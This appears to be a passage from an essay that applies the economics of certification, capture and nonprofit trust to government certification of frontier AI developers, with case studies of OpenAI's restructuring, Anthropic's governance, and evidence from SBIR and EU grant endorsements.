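Testing every seller creates the most value, but the certifier earns nothing from it. A seller with almost no chance of passing will pay almost nothing for a test, so the certifier can get everyone tested only by testing for free. More generally, a real test is worth most to confident sellers, who are likely to pass. To stop them from choosing the cheap certificates meant for weaker sellers, the certifier must let them keep some of the gain, and in this example it earns the most by testing nobody.

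When uncertainty hurts buyers more, the monopolist does some testing and gives the most informative tests to sellers who are already confident. For example, if a product with chance θ of being good brings in θ⁴, sellers who think their chance is above two thirds get a test that fully reveals whether the product is good, and the others get a less informative one.

This bias is a problem for frontier AI because a developer's confidence in its model is worth little if the developer doesn't know what the model can do. Celik and Strausz suggest that regulators could set minimum standards for tests, though tougher tests might discourage weaker sellers from applying, and buyers would then lose some soft information. Their result depends on flat fees. A certifier that charged only for favourable results could test everything and still collect the whole gain, but regulators often forbid such pricing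 for fear of manipulation. A tax-funded agency has no profit to protect by testing too little, but its budget could still limit how much it tests. Celik and Strausz's model leaves out the cost of testing, which is considerable for a frontier system.

### Bribes and the value of a good name

All these certifiers report truthfully, but a certifier can also serve the companies it certifies instead of the people who rely on its mark. Economists call this *capture*. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) asked when a certifier's concern for its reputation would prevent it.

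In his model, a new seller arrives in each period. The certifier can test the product for a fee and report its exact quality, or take a bribe and give the product the top grade untested. Buyers learn the true quality after using the product, and a certifier that has lied never gets another customer, so it weighs one bribe against all its future income.

If product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, testing is free and the certifier charges a fee of 25, sellers with quality below 50 don't apply. Their products sell for 25, their average quality. The top grade would let any of them sell at 100, so each would pay a bribe of up to 75. An honest certifier earns an average of 12.5 per period, so the largest bribe equals six periods of honest income.

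| Fee | Largest bribe from a seller who would not apply | Honest income per period | Bribe in periods of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| 25 | 75 | 12.5 | 6.0 |
| 29 | 71 | 12.2 | 5.8 |

Whether the certifier refuses depends on its patience, δ, which is what one unit of income in the next period is worth to it today. With quality measured from 0 to 1, a fee *p* and a testing cost *c*, it stays honest if

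λ(1 − *p*) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] · (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*)

The left side is the value of the bribe, and λ is the share of it the certifier can enjoy. Cash has a λ of 1. A favour, such as the consulting work that the auditor Andersen allegedly got from Enron, has a lower λ because it is worth less to the receiver than it costs the giver. The right side is the present value of future honest income, which equals nine periods' income if δ is 0.9. The certifier in the example is therefore honest at a fee of 25 but not at a fee of 10.

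High fees thus help keep a certifier honest, because they give it more to lose. Strausz showed that honesty may even require a higher fee than a monopolist would choose. In this example, a monopolist would charge 25, and honesty requires more than that only in the narrow range of δ between about 0.854 and 0.857.

The effect of sharing the market is larger. If two certifiers each do half of the work at a fee of 25, each earns 6.25 per period, but a dishonest seller will still pay either of them 75. The bribe is worth twelve periods' income, and a δ of 0.9 is no longer enough to keep them honest. Strausz concluded that honest certification is a natural monopoly. The same reasoning explains why sellers use a certifier instead of relying on their own word. A certifier that takes one bribe risks the future business of many sellers, whereas a seller that lies risks only its own future sales.

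Competition can make certifiers disclose more while giving each of them less reason to be truthful, but theoretical results on honesty are mixed. Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, found that competition disciplines certifiers when each seller can use only one of them. They also found that a monopolist's reputation for accuracy sometimes drives away weak sellers, and the certifier loses their fees. A certifier that cares about its reputation may then make its reports less accurate. However, in the model in *Opacity and honest certification* (2013), noisy disclosure can help a certifier stay credible by making honest certification more attractive to good producers.

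### When false passes stay hidden

Strausz's buyers always find out if the certifier lied. Buyers of a credence good may never find out, and this weakens the restraint. A simple inequality, meant only as an illustration, includes the chance of exposure. A certifier resists a false pass worth *B* to it only if

*B* < δ · *d* · *R*

where δ is its patience, *d* is the chance that the false pass comes to light, and *R* is the value of the credibility it would then lose. With *B* = 10, δ = 0.9 and *R* = 100, the chance of detection must exceed 10/90, or about 11%.

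For rare disasters it may be much lower. Suppose that only a serious accident can expose a false pass, and that the careless developer's system has a one-in-fifty chance of causing one during its year on sale. The right side is then 1.8, and a certifier would issue a false pass for any gain larger than that. If a second examiner rechecked one certificate in eight and always recognised a false pass, the right side would be at least 11.25, enough to outweigh a gain of 10. Rechecking can therefore partly replace the experience that exposes false passes for ordinary goods, if the second examiner is honest and competent.

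Buyers who know that a certifier is tempted to pass poor products will discount its marks, but this doesn't remove the temptation. *The Credibility of Certifiers* (Stolper 2011) describes this problem. Suppose 100 sellers have good products, at least as many have poor ones, and a good product is worth 30 more to buyers. Each false pass costs the certifier 20 in expected fines and concealment. If buyers trusted the mark completely, sellers would pay 30 for it, so selling a false pass would be profitable. Buyers foresee this, and the market settles at 50 false passes and a mark worth only 20. The certifier collects 3,000 from 150 marks, the same as it would have collected from 100 honest ones at 30, but cheating has also cost it 1,000.

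The certifier would be better off honest, but its promise to be honest isn't believable, because it would profit from cheating once buyers believed the promise. Heavier penalties can help the certifier. If a false pass costs it 25 instead of 20, it sells only 20 false passes and its profit rises from 2,000 to 2,500. Stolper found that a certifier may welcome tougher fines for this reason, although it would lobby against them if its costs followed a different pattern.

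A certifier's clean record is also limited reassurance. Stolper cites a model by Mathis and colleagues in which a credit rating agency first builds a reputation for honesty and then exploits it. In another model, by Bolton and colleagues, agencies may inflate their ratings when many investors take them at face value and the expected punishment is light. Many buyers of AI systems would probably take a new government mark at face value.

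### Can good intentions replace exposure?

If nobody can ever expose a false pass, a certifier will be honest only if honesty serves its own goals. *Honest versus Misleading Certification* (Mahenc, 2015) models a market in which consumers never learn whether a good is green (harmless to the environment) or brown. The certifier puts a weight α on social welfare and 1 − α on its own revenue. For example, α might reflect the balance between public and industry representatives on its oversight board.

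Besides the label, consumers in the model can judge a product by its price. Green goods cost more to make, so a green label on a cheap product is suspicious. But the price also includes the certifier's fee, which consumers can't see, so the certifier can use the fee to make a brown good as expensive as a green one.

Suppose that a green good is worth 3.5 to everyone, and that the least efficient producer can make a green unit for 1.5 and a brown one for 1. A certifier that cares only about revenue charges 2 for truthfully labelling a green good, which then sells at 3.5. If it truthfully labels a brown good, some consumers don't buy, and it can collect at most 1.53 per consumer. If it labels the brown good green and charges 2.5, everyone still buys at 3.5. The certifier earns more by lying than by labelling either good truthfully, because the brown good costs less to make and leaves more of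 the price for the certifier to take.

Mahenc found that no honest equilibrium exists when α, the certifier's weight on welfare, is one half or less. When α is greater, an honest equilibrium still requires the green good to be worth more than (5α − 2)/[2(2α − 1)], on a scale where 1 is the largest loss any consumer feels from knowing that a good is brown. That threshold is 3.75 when α is 0.55, so a certifier with this weight could not be honest in the example, where the green good is worth 3.5. The threshold falls to 2.5 when α is 0.6 and to 1.5 when α is 1.

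A certifier that cares only about welfare can therefore be honest, but it still has a motive to lie, because welfare in the model depends on what consumers believe. People who wrongly think they bought a green good don't feel bad about it, so the lie makes them happier. Government officials could reason the same way about AI. If they count public reassurance as a benefit in itself, they might see a false pass as a public service until something goes wrong.

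### The state as certifier

A state agency can gain from a false pass without taking bribes. A minister may want to announce a large investment, or to see a domestic company win customers abroad. These political gains are part of *B* in the illustrative inequality. Their size in AI depends on the particular government, but the other terms differ for almost any state.

Patience is one of them. The minister who approves a mark may leave office before anyone discovers that it was false. If the truth takes three years to come out and the minister has an even chance of still being in office by then, the 0.9 in the example becomes 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 0.36. The chance of detection needed to deter a false pass then rises from 11% to 27%.

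A public agency may also have less to lose from lost credibility than a private certifier, which has no customers if nobody trusts it. The agency may keep its budget, staff and legal powers after a scandal. If it would lose only 30 instead of 100, the chance of detection must exceed 37% to keep it honest, or 91% with the impatient minister as well. Tax funding removes the future fees that keep Strausz's certifier honest.

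Strausz's reasoning about concentrated reputations also supports a counterargument. The state certifies medicines, aircraft and food too, and if a false pass for an AI developer made people doubt those marks, the state would lose more than any private certifier could. This restrains the decision-maker only if that person cares about the loss. Career officials, or an agency head whose term outlasts the government's, have more reason to care than a minister facing an election. Publishing the evidence behind each mark would also help, by making outsiders more likely to spot a false pass while the people responsible are still in office.

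### Refusing good applicants

Officials can also be too cautious. The hospital in the earlier example, with 30 to gain and 70 to lose, needed to be more than 70% confident that a developer was careful. An official who would suffer the full 70 in blame for a bad approval but get only 3 in credit for a good one would approve a developer only if it was at least 96% likely to be careful. He would refuse even a developer that had passed the very tough test described earlier, because passing makes it only 90% likely to be careful.

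A certifier will seldom get into trouble for refusing a company. An accident publicly exposes a bad approval, while a company wrongly turned away can complain but can hardly prove that it deserved the mark. Because refusing is safer for the certifier, buyers should take an approval very seriously and read little into its absence. But if the certifier refuses nearly everyone, careful companies will stop paying to apply, and the mark will be too rare to be of much use.

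Some certifiers may refuse good products for reasons other than blame. Mahenc describes a model by Feddersen and Gilligan in which an environmental activist falsely labels a green good as brown to reduce total sales and the damage they cause. A certifier who thought the world would be better with less AI would have a similar motive.

A public certifier's willingness to approve developers depends partly on its officials' risk of being blamed for accidents. While accidents are rare and hard to trace to a particular approval, blame is unlikely and the political gain from approving is immediate. After one notorious accident, the same officials may refuse almost everyone. The number of developers holding the mark could therefore change because officials have become more or less afraid of blame, even if the developers are the same as before.

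### What buyers can learn from a biased adviser

An endorsement may be only the opinion of someone with a stake in the outcome. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed adviser who can't prove what he says and whose interests differ from the listener's. In this model, the adviser reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and his advice can be more informative the closer his interests are to the listener's.

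Suppose that quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100, and that an adviser wants buyers to believe it is 10 points higher than it is. He can't credibly report an exact number, since buyers would expect him to exaggerate. He can convey at most whether quality is above or below 30. If he wanted to exaggerate by only 2 points, he could credibly distinguish five ranges. At 25 points or more, he could convey nothing.

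An adviser who leans towards praise is most informative when he criticises. In the two-range case, "below 30" narrows quality down to a band 30 points wide, while "above 30" leaves a band of 70.

Calvert's 1985 model of political advice showed explicitly how biased advice can be valuable. The table applies this idea to three advisers who assess the same developers, half of whom are careful.

| Adviser | Approves careful developers | Approves careless developers | Chance of being careful after approval | Chance of being careful after refusal |
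|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Eager to approve | 99% | 70% | 59% | 3% |
| Eager to refuse | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |

Suppose a firm badly wants an AI system and will give it up only if the developer is less than 10% likely to be careful. The firm gains nothing by asking the neutral adviser, because it would buy even after a refusal, but a refusal from the adviser who is eager to approve would change its mind. Calvert showed that under some reasonable conditions a rational decision maker should choose sources this way, even if biased advice is no cheaper. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the model to foreign policy and argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser warns a leader of dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

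Voters seem to reason somewhat like this. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) found that newspaper endorsements of the Democratic presidential candidate moved readers less when they came from left-leaning papers than from neutral or right-leaning ones. Endorsements of the Republican likewise moved readers less when they came from right-leaning papers. The effects were small. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election study shows* (2008), unsurprising endorsements changed the preferences of less than 1% of voters, and surprising ones up to 3%.

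By the same logic, buyers who know that a government favours its own AI companies learn little when it praises one of them and much more when it refuses one. Its approval of a foreign rival would also be informative. But while newspaper readers have had years to learn which way their paper leans, buyers may not know that the government has a stake. Those who don't will take its praise for a neutral judgement and, on the table's figures, will think the developer 80% likely to be careful when the right figure is 59%.

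A certifier with no stake in the outcome may know less than one with a stake. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult an adviser who shares her aims, a better-informed one who is more biased, or both. If she starts by consulting both and the better-informed adviser becomes more biased, she may drop the one who shares her aims, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, she eventually replaces the informed adviser. Buyers of AI systems could face a similar choice between a government that can demand access to a developer's models and records but wants the company to succeed, and an independent laboratory that has no such interest but sees only what the company shows it.

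## Can a government certify a company's intent?

Even a government with full access to a developer's models and records couldn't look up the developer's intent, because that intent partly concerns sacrifices for the public that the company hasn't yet had to make. Its past choices can be ambiguous too. If two developers each delay a launch after a worrying test, one to protect the public and the other for fear of a lawsuit, their records may look much the same.

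A company's founders, engineers, directors and investors may also have different motives, and what the company does depends on who wins when they disagree. A public body can therefore certify only proxies for intent: the company's legal form, the duties that bind it, its past conduct, and any sacrifices a self-interested company would not have made.

### Why people trust nonprofits

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the standard argument for trusting nonprofits in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). A nonprofit may earn a profit but may not pay it out to the people who control it, a rule Hansmann called the nondistribution constraint. Someone who pays a charity to feed people overseas can't see whether the food arrives. The owner of an ordinary company could send less food and keep the difference. The head of a nonprofit could also send less, but would have less to gain from it.

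The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer went further in *Not-for-profit Entrepreneurs* (2001), showing that even a completely self-interested founder may choose nonprofit status. Suppose careless work costs nothing, careful work costs 100, and customers can't tell them apart. The worry and lost reputation from careless work would be as bad for the manager as losing 60. If she owns the firm, she keeps the whole 100 she saves by being careless, so she will be. If she runs a nonprofit, she can enjoy the saving only indirectly, through a nicer office or an easier life. That might be worth 40 to her, which is less than 60, so she will be careful.

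Customers who understand this will pay more to the nonprofit. If they pay 250 for work they trust and 100 for work they don't, the manager gets 40 as an owner (100 minus the 60). As head of the nonprofit she has a surplus of 150, worth 60 to her in comforts. She chooses nonprofit status because it leaves her better off, so her choice is no evidence of good intent. Customers can still rely on her, because the legal form has weakened her temptation to cheat them.

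The argument depends on three premises. First, the state must enforce the nondistribution constraint. If the manager can raise her own salary, a saving of 100 might be worth 70 to her, and she will be careless. Second, the temptation must be moderate, since a saving of 200 would be worth 80 to her even if she could take it only as comforts. Third, the temptation must be financial. The head of an AI laboratory may care more about being the first to build a powerful system, or about fame or influence, and the constraint does not limit these. This may be the argument's weakest point for frontier AI.

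Evidence from health care is mixed. Nursing homes are a good test because many residents can't judge their care or easily leave. Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies of these homes in 2009. In 40 of the studies, every statistically significant comparison favoured nonprofit homes, while in only 3 did every one favour for-profit homes. The rest had less consistent results. But in *Hospital Ownership and Cost and Quality of Care* (2001), Sloan and colleagues found that hospital ownership made no difference to older American patients' survival or recovery after events such as strokes and hip fractures. Nonprofit status seems to improve care in some markets but doesn't guarantee it.

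### Charities and public benefit corporations

Some AI developers are instead public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies with a public purpose written into their charters. Unlike a charity, a PBC can pay its profits to its owners.

| | US charity | Delaware PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Can insiders take the profits? | No, apart from reasonable pay | Yes, as stockholders |
| What must directors pursue? | The charitable purpose | A balance of stockholders' returns, the interests of people affected, and the stated public benefit |
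| Who can enforce this in court? | Mainly the state attorney general | Stockholders with enough shares |

Registering as a charity or a public benefit corporation (PBC) is weak evidence of intent. A charity's founders describe their purpose and accept limits on what they can take from it, and officials can check the paperwork and later the accounts. Delaware requires a PBC to name a public benefit, but doesn't examine whether its founders care about it.

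The difference in enforcement matters more. In California, the attorney general supervises charities and protects their assets. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Nobody has that role for a PBC. Under Delaware law, only stockholders who hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, can sue to enforce a listed PBC's balancing duty. An investment fund can easily meet that threshold, but a person harmed by the company's AI system can't sue on this ground without buying shares. Most stockholders have little reason to demand more caution.

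Public benefit corporation (PBC) status protects directors who want to put safety first, because stockholders can't insist that the directors' only duty is profit. But Anthropic, which is a PBC, wrote that the form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders" or align their incentives with the public's interests. Certifying that a company is a PBC therefore shows that its directors may put the public first at some cost to stockholders, but it is little evidence that they will.

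### What the attorneys general examined at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. It set up a for-profit business in 2019 and later wanted to end the nonprofit's control of it to make raising money easier. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, and California's, Rob Bonta, also investigated. OpenAI changed its plan. The business became a public benefit corporation still controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and in October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object.

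Jennings focused on whether the safety mission would come before profit, and whether the nonprofit would keep control and get a fair deal in money and access to technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025) reported that she hired outside lawyers and financial analysts. They were the right experts to assess control and fair value, but not to judge whether an AI system is safe.

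The two officials obtained substantial conditions:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may attend the PBC's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
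- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including that chair, must not sit on the PBC's board.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds a public report at least once a year, regular meetings with Bonta's office, and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the PBC's control or mission. The memorandum doesn't give the attorney general a veto over such changes, although he reserved all his existing legal rights. The nonprofit keeps control only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its own board may decide to give up.

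These conditions are more useful as limits on OpenAI's future conduct than as evidence of its intent. The restructuring opened the way to billions of dollars of investment, so a company that cared only about money would also have accepted the conditions. Agreeing to them was no harder for a self-interested company than for a public-spirited one, so it does not meet Spence's condition.

### What their non-objection attests

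The non-objection means that two public officials reviewed the plan, bargained over it, and saw no reason to block it. It doesn't certify that OpenAI's models are safe, that the nonprofit will use its powers, that the company will put the public first, or even that OpenAI's account of itself was accurate. According to the memorandum's last paragraph, the attorney general is "expressly and solely relying upon" information and representations that OpenAI asserted to be true.

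Few customers will read that paragraph, and the public descriptions of the deal were much more favorable. Jennings's office announced that Delaware had secured "action on safety from global AI leader". OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the structure maintained "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today".

Taylor said the company had made several changes because of its talks with the two offices, and that these had improved OpenAI. He also wrote that OpenAI "remains a nonprofit". The Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) likewise described an agreement for OpenAI to stay a nonprofit. *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, from the news site Transformer, announced the same deal as "It's official: OpenAI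 is a for-profit company." Each description fits part of the structure, since a nonprofit controls a business whose investors can profit. A customer who hears only that officials kept OpenAI a nonprofit may think Hansmann's constraint covers the whole enterprise, when it covers only the foundation.

Critics doubted that the nonprofit really controlled OpenAI's business. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). A coalition of more than 60 Californian nonprofits had wanted OpenAI to hand its assets to an independent charity. Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that began as a nonprofit, had done something similar when it gave over $3 billion in stock to two foundations. One coalition member saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest"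 in letting the same people serve on the boards of both the nonprofit and the business, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). OpenAI's lawyers had already rejected the coalition's case in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), writing that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

The critics' worry about overlapping boards is reasonable, because all but two of the nonprofit's directors may end up overseeing themselves. The foundation also held about 26% of the business, worth some $130 billion, so a safety decision that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the foundation $13 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. Its directors can't keep that money for themselves, but they may still be reluctant to lose it. The best evidence of independence would be a record of the safety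 committee delaying or stopping releases against managers' wishes.

### Anthropic's form and its changed commitments

Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general had a charitable mission to protect when the company changed its commitments. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, largely because they thought OpenAI wasn't taking safety seriously enough. It is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. To strengthen that structure, it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

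Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its shares went on sale to the public, describes a structure in which the trust generally elects a majority of the board. The founders get 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust is a check on outside investors but a weaker one on the people who run the company.

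The filing also carries a warning that no regulator has approved the shares or vouched for the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Delaware's announcement about OpenAI had no comparable warning.

Anthropic's best-known promise was its Responsible Scaling Policy. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described the policy's core as a pledge to stop building AI systems if their capabilities outstripped the company's ability to control them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. By October, on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's position was that slowing down would help only if it happened across the industry.

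On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and of weakening its pledges. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and, as Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, people who want AI built as fast as possible.

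That breadth of criticism is less informative than it looks. Someone who wants faster AI may object to Anthropic's support for regulation, whatever they think of its safety. Criticism from former allies should count for more because it runs against their expected bias. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some prominent safety researchers had broken with the company.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the center. A month earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given more specific evidence. He said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

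Those decisions probably cost Anthropic sales, but they are evidence of intent only if a self-interested company wouldn't have made them. Suppose the delay cost $2 billion but earned a reputation for caution worth $3 billion. A company that cared only about money would have delayed too. If the reputation was worth only $500 million, the delay is much better evidence. Outsiders can't easily tell which is closer to the truth, but an official who could read the company's forecasts from before the decision might.

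Both sides agree that Anthropic is building very powerful AI, says that such AI is dangerous, and no longer promises to pause alone. They disagree about whether a company with good intentions would act this way. Anthropic's leaders argue that others will build the technology anyway, so it is better for a careful company to be at the front. Nate Soares, a signatory, replied in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances. A government that certified Anthropic's intent, or refused to, would have to take a side in this argument, and inspecting the company could not settle it.

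### How good intentions drift

A certificate of intent that was true when the government issued it can become false within a few years, even if nobody lied. If a company's intent has a 90% chance of surviving each year, the certificate has only a 59% chance of still being true after five years.

Money is one cause. The nonprofit manager in the earlier example stopped being careful when the savings from carelessness rose from 100 to 200, though her character hadn't changed. The money at stake for frontier developers has grown far more than that. Anthropic grew from a small group of researchers to more than 5,000 employees, and its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, before falling towards $1 trillion. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

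A company's intent can also change when leaders join or leave. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within days, and some board members quit while others lost influence. A certificate based on the old board's independence would have been out of date within weeks, even though the nonprofit kept the same legal power over the business.

Competition is harder to judge because it can change what a company does without changing its intent. A company loses little by promising to pause when no rival is close. Once rivals are close, pausing would set it back much more and may protect the public less, because the rivals would carry on. The company might therefore drop the promise because it now cares more about money, or because it sincerely thinks that pausing alone has become useless, but the result is the same for a customer who relied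 on the promise.

A certifier could limit the damage by making certificates expire quickly and reviewing them after major events, such as a stock market listing, a change of control or the weakening of a safety policy. California's memorandum does some of this for OpenAI. It requires notice of changes to the PBC's mission, its control and the safety committee's authority, but not of a decision to weaken the company's safety policy.

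### What a state can check instead

| Proxy | What officials can check | How far it supports an inference of good intent |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | The charter, who owns the shares, and who can take the profits | Very little, because a self-interested founder may choose the same form |
| Binding duties | The contracts, who can enforce them, and whether anyone has | Little, though duties can improve conduct whatever the intent |
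| Past conduct | Whether the company kept its promises, especially when that was expensive | Moderately, until its money, leaders or rivals change |
| Costly sacrifices | Forecasts and internal records from before the decision | Most, if nobody forced the company and it expected little in return |

Bayes' rule shows why the last proxy is the strongest. Suppose half of companies are public-spirited and the rest are self-interested. If 90% of the public-spirited companies and 60% of the self-interested ones would make a well-publicised sacrifice, seeing a company make one should raise a buyer's confidence that it is public-spirited only from 50% to 60%. If 50% of the public-spirited companies and 5% of the self-interested ones would make a sacrifice that brings little reward, seeing it should raise her confidence to 91%. But such sacrifices are rare, and once a government gives marks for them,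 they bring a reward and so become weaker evidence of intent.

A government would therefore do better to certify particular facts than to call a company public-spirited. For example, it could certify that a safety committee independent of the company's managers has the power to stop a release, that the committee used this power twice last year, and that the delays cost the company a specific amount. Officials can check each of these facts, and buyers can judge the company's intent from them.

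## Has government endorsement persuaded investors?

Governments have endorsed small companies for decades by giving them research grants, and economists have studied whether investors followed. These studies are the most direct tests of whether a state's choice of a company informs outsiders. Many concern Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), an American programme that Congress authorised in 1982 and eleven federal agencies run. The law limits its awards to $305,000 for the first phase and $2 million for the second (Cohen et al., 2026). Because the endorsement comes with money, its effect is hard to isolate. Investors may back a winning company because the government approved of it or because of the work that the money paid for.

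### The case that awards certify quality

Investors in young technology companies face Akerlof's problem, since the founders know much more about the companies than the investors do. Venture capital firms, which specialise in such companies, scrutinise them intensely and have historically funded only about 1% of the business plans they receive. In *Public Venture Capital*, the economist Josh Lerner argued that if public awards could certify good companies, other investors could invest in them with confidence.

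*The Government as Venture Capitalist* (Lerner, 1999) followed 1,435 SBIR winners and similar companies over ten years. The winners grew significantly faster and were more likely to attract venture capital, but winning several awards brought no further improvement. This makes sense if investors learn all they can from the government's opinion when a company wins its first award. If the money were what helped, later awards should have helped too.

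The winners' advantage was also larger in high-technology industries. Lerner expected this because outsiders find it harder to judge a company whose main assets are ideas, so official approval should help such a company more. He considered a rival explanation, that officials pick companies that would have succeeded anyway and take the credit. If so, he thought, the advantage should be larger in low-technology industries, where success is easier to predict.

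Both patterns have other explanations. Money, like approval, may help most where investors are hardest to convince, and a company that wins many awards may be better at writing applications than at selling products. Lerner acknowledged a more basic problem, that winners may have done better because they were better companies to begin with. Matching winners with similar companies helps only if the researcher can observe the differences that matter.

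### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, dealt with this difficulty by comparing companies that had all applied for the same awards. She obtained confidential rankings of applicants to the Energy Department's part of SBIR. An earlier version of her study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), explains that officials rank the applicants in each competition, about ten on average, without knowing how many will get an award. A separate office then decides that number, usually one or two. Companies just above and just below the cut-off should therefore be much alike apart from the award.

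A first-phase award, then worth $150,000, raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Howell gave three main reasons for attributing this increase to the money rather than the endorsement.

The first comes from the rankings, which investors never see. Apart from the jump at the cut-off, a company's rank did not predict whether it would get venture capital. If officials could recognise good companies, higher-ranked companies should have done better, even when winners and losers are compared separately. Good and bad companies therefore seemed about equally likely to win, so a rational investor should have learned nothing from the officials' choice.

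Howell's second reason is that second-phase awards, worth $1 million and given after another round of selection, had no measurable effect on venture capital, though these estimates were imprecise. If one approval impressed investors, a second should have impressed them further. She concluded that the first award helps because it pays for a prototype or an early test, which lets investors see for themselves whether the technology works.

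Finally, she interviewed thirty investors, and nearly all said they learned little from an award itself. "SBIRs have no signal value," said Matthew Nordan, then at the venture capital firm Venrock. A few thought an award was a small point in a company's favour. The interviews are the weakest of the three reasons, because people don't always know what influences them.

The argument from rankings also has a gap. Investors can't see who applied and lost, so they learn from an award both that a company applied and that it won. Applying can take one or two employees two months. If companies willing to do this are better than other start-ups, an award would be good news even if officials chose the winners at random.

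A government award could equally be a bad sign. Founders told Howell that once they had private money, applying for more public money was often not worth the trouble. Of the first-phase winners that didn't apply for a second award, 19% had venture capital within two years of the first, compared with 9% of those that applied and lost and 8% of those that applied and won. The best companies may be the least interested in official approval, as with the careful AI developer whose expert customers already trust it.

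Howell wrote in the earlier version that she could not rule out certification, and she wrote in the published abstract only that it "likely does not explain the grant effect". Her later work also weakens Lerner's argument from repeated awards. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs*, found that each award a company had already won reduced the effect of a new one on its patents by 20%. Patents depend mainly on a company's research, not on what investors think of the company, so repeated awards can lose their effect for reasons unrelated to certification.

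### An endorsement without the money

The European Union has endorsed some companies without funding them. Its SME Instrument, a scheme modelled on SBIR, offered small companies grants of €0.5 million to €2.5 million. Four outside experts scored each proposal, and a company needed 12 points out of 15 to qualify. The EU didn't have enough money for every qualifying company, so it gave the rest a certificate called the Seal of Excellence, which was meant to help them find money elsewhere.

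Santoleri, Mina and colleagues (2024), in *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants*, used the seal to test the effect of approval alone. Their data cover 14,904 applications and 719 grants in 176 competitions between 2014 and 2017. In the average competition, 7% of applicants won a grant and 36% got the seal.

The grants raised a company's chance of attracting private equity (investment in exchange for a share of the company) by about 7 to 12 percentage points, when the average chance was 4%. To find the effect of the seal, Santoleri and colleagues compared unsuccessful applicants that held it with those that did not. The table converts the estimates in the 2022 version of their paper into percentages, with 95% ranges in brackets.

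| Outcome | All applicants without a grant | Only those within ten ranks of the seal's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of private equity | −0.1 points (−1.5 to +1.3) | −0.6 points (−3.7 to +2.5) |
| Assets | +3% (−3 to +9) | 0% (−17 to +20) |
| Employees | +2% (−2 to +6) | +7% (−7 to +24) |
| Revenue | +8% (+1 to +16) | +5% (−17 to +33) |
| Chance of failure | −1.1 points (−2.5 to +0.3) | −3.0 points (−6.7 to +0.7) |

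The first comparison is more precise but includes companies far from the threshold, so it relies on adjusting correctly for rank. The second compares more similar companies, but fewer of them. Both rule out an effect on private equity as large as the grant's, but the second can't rule out a gain of 2.5 percentage points, more than half the average chance. So there is good evidence that the seal did much less than a grant, but weaker evidence that it had no effect.

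Only revenue has a clearly positive estimate, and only in the first comparison. Santoleri and colleagues made twelve such estimates, including those for patents, so one could easily look significant by chance.

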